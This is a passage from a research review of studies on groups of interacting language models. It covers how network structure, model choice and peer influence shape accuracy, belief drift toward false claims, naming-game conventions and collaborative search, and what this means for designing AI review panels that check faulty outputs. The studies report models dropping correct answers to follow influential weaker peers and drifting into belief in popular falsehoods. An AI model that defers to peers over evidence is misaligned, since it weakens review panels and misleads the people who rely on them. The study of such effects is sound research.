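| Strong and correct | 80% | 87% |
| Weak but correct | 55% | 73% |
| Weak and incorrect | 16% | 42% |
| Strong-looking but incorrect | 8% | 22% |

High status helped weak, incorrect evidence most and strong, correct evidence least. A panel could avoid this by hiding the reviewers' records from each other and giving the better reviewers more weight only in the final decision. The extra weight may not help much, since weighting judges by accuracy helped little in Kohli's study.

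Das and Roy describe one discussion in which an accurate model abandoned its answer of 122 after an influential but weaker model made a division error and got 124. One of their tables lists 124 as the right answer, so the example may be mislabelled. They also tested a rule that limits changes of answer the evidence doesn't support. The rule removed most of the harm, and the groups' accuracy after discussion was between 0.3 points below and 1.0 point above their accuracy before it.

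They then changed only the network, keeping the models and their first answers the same. Accuracy rose in all five networks they tried. It rose most in the complete and hierarchical networks and more gradually in the ring and the sparse network, but the margins of error overlapped substantially. The same hierarchical network produced the largest improvement when the accurate models had the most influence, but lowered accuracy when they did not.

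The network can make little difference in groups this small. In a ring of four, each model is already connected to two of the other three, so a complete network adds only one more connection per model.

*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in larger structures such as chains and trees. In groups that mixed models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, more members ended up with the correct answer when the larger models had more links. Giving the correct background text to a well-connected model also helped. The orchestrator is usually the best-connected member of a review panel, which is a reason to use a strong model in that role.

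### When the model matters more than the network

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how language models change their beliefs when shown a peer's. The study tested eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 45 claims: 15 true, 15 uncertain, and 15 popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar showed a model a conversation in which it had apparently given a claim a probability of, say, 35%, told it that a peer put the probability at 80%, and asked for a new estimate. The study made 73,080 measurements, including some with no message from a peer.

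Classical theories of consensus assume that people average the opinions they hear, so opinions of 35% and 80% should produce a new estimate between the two. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside the range between the two opinions. When the opinions differed by at least 30 points, 5% to 24% of new estimates moved away from the peer's. This happens partly because the models' estimates drift even without input from a peer.

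Changing who talks to whom doesn't stop small drifts in belief from adding up. If every round of discussion raises the average belief in a claim by two percentage points, a group that starts at 30% will reach 90% after 30 rounds, whether or not the claim is true.

Dhayalkar then ran real groups of 12 identical agents for eight rounds on a complete network, a ring, a star and a "small-world" network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones. Changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. On average, final belief in false claims was 14% in groups of Llama 3.1 8B and 79% in groups of Gemma 3 4B.

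In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measurements, the number and arrangement of links between agents explained none of the differences in the final average belief. Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. Switching the wording of messages between neutral, assertive, hedged and wordy moved the final average by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model.

These results don't justify a conclusion as broad as the paper's title. An agent heard only one neighbour per round, even in the complete network, so Dhayalkar changed whom the agents heard from but not how much they heard. In Zollman's model, an agent sees far more results in a complete network than in a ring. All the agents in a group were also copies of one model, so no network could give a better model more influence. The messages contained no evidence, and the real groups discussed only two false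 claims. Dhayalkar also cautions that much larger models may behave differently.

The measurement could help a developer choose reviewers. A model that becomes more likely to accept known errors after receiving almost any message is a poor candidate for a panel whose reviewers talk to each other.

### Agreeing on conventions

Networks have clearer effects when agents need to agree on something that has no right answer. In the "naming game", two agents at a time each choose a word, and both score points if the words match. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated this game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents whose choices followed the measured behaviour of GPT-4o and three other models. The sparsest network, with four neighbours per agent, slowed agreement up to twelvefold.

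The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most often on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "tall" and "short". "Tall" won at least 99.5% of the runs on the complete network, and "short" won at least 94.5% on the sparsest.

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established word. On the network where agents' numbers of links were most unequal, the median share needed was 3% of the population if the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they held the least connected ones. Dhayalkar's simulated agents were much harder to persuade. When 10% of them insisted on the truth, the average belief moved by at most 15 points.

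One likely reason for the difference is that the naming game rewards agents for matching each other. If a developer rewarded reviewers for agreeing, the panel's verdict could become a convention too, and a few well-connected reviewers could set it.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose among ten letters, on the eight networks from Mason and Watts's experiment with people. Networks with tight local clusters kept more rival letters in use than networks with short paths between agents. When agents remembered ten past interactions instead of two, the clustered networks settled sooner, but their agents stayed divided between different letters. Clusters also preserve diversity in simulations of science, but here the diversity was not transient and did not give way to agreement.

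### Searching with new evidence

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) is the closest test of the findings about people. Groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, were connected in the same eight networks and searched a 101-by-101 grid for the square with the highest score. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a square, learned its score, and saw everything its three neighbours had tried. Unlike the debaters, these agents received new evidence in every round.

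With the ordinary instructions, the network made no clear difference. The agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so the first round gave the group one piece of information instead of 16.

He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first square at random. This raised the average score over the whole game by 9.4 points out of 100. The network also now affected scores, which were about two points higher on the network with the shortest paths than on the one with the longest. Mason and Watts had found an effect in the same direction among people. The network had no clear effect on final-round scores, because most agents had gathered in the same area by then.

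The agents copied more than people did, but their copying was less closely linked to high scores. With random starts, 86% of the agents' later choices were within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. The correlation between how much individuals copied and how well they scored was 0.69 for people, 0.42 for agents with random starts and 0.25 for agents with the ordinary instructions.

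Reviewers that run the same model may likewise all start with the same part of a program. If so, giving each a different starting point could help more than changing who reads whose findings. But He and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task.

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimates how many links a group of agents needs before its wrong hypotheses die out. The agents had to test hypotheses, which resembles looking for the cause of a bug. A group needs more links when its agents report results incompletely. Agents that wrote their own messages often omitted negative results, the results that could rule a hypothesis out. They also tended to build on the confirmed parts of a hypothesis and leave its wrong parts untested. Models that reasoned better converged on the most informative experiments, so the group explored a narrower range of possibilities.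 Requiring agents to list every test and its outcome, including tests that found nothing, would address the omission of negative results.

### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things when they changed the network.

| | Peers an agent hears per round | New evidence during the discussion | Effect of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Always two | No | None clear |
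| Dhayalkar | Always one | No | Much smaller than that of the model |
| He and colleagues | Always three | Yes | About two points, only with random starts |
| Gou and Liu | Two or five | No | Complete network two points better than a ring |
| Das and Roy | One to three | No | Complete and hierarchical networks slightly better |

In the first three studies, an agent hears the same number of peers on every network, so the results can show whether it matters which peers an agent hears, but not whether it should hear fewer. The last two studies varied the number, and their results slightly favour hearing more peers. Li, Du and colleagues, however, found that fewer links worked as well or better.

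The weak effects in these five studies don't contradict Zollman's result, because none of the studies recreates the conditions in which his ring does best. Four gave the agents no new evidence. In the fifth, every score was exact, so an unlucky result could not turn the group away from a good area.

Model size may also matter. Dhayalkar's models were small and drifted a lot, which could hide the effect of a network. But Wang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for any way of choosing two peers when they used GPT-5.6 Luna, so larger models don't necessarily make the network more important. The large differences that Das and Roy found came from having a better reviewer in a particular position in the network, which can't happen in a group of identical models.

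None of these experiments measures how many faulty outputs a panel catches or how many sound ones it wrongly flags. Most score answers to questions, where a group can improve without any member finding an error. Dhayalkar's experiment comes closest, because believing a false claim resembles missing an error, but its real groups discussed only four claims. A direct test would give the same reviewers a set of faulty and sound programs, let them run code, and vary only how many of the others' test results each reviewer sees before choosing what to test next.
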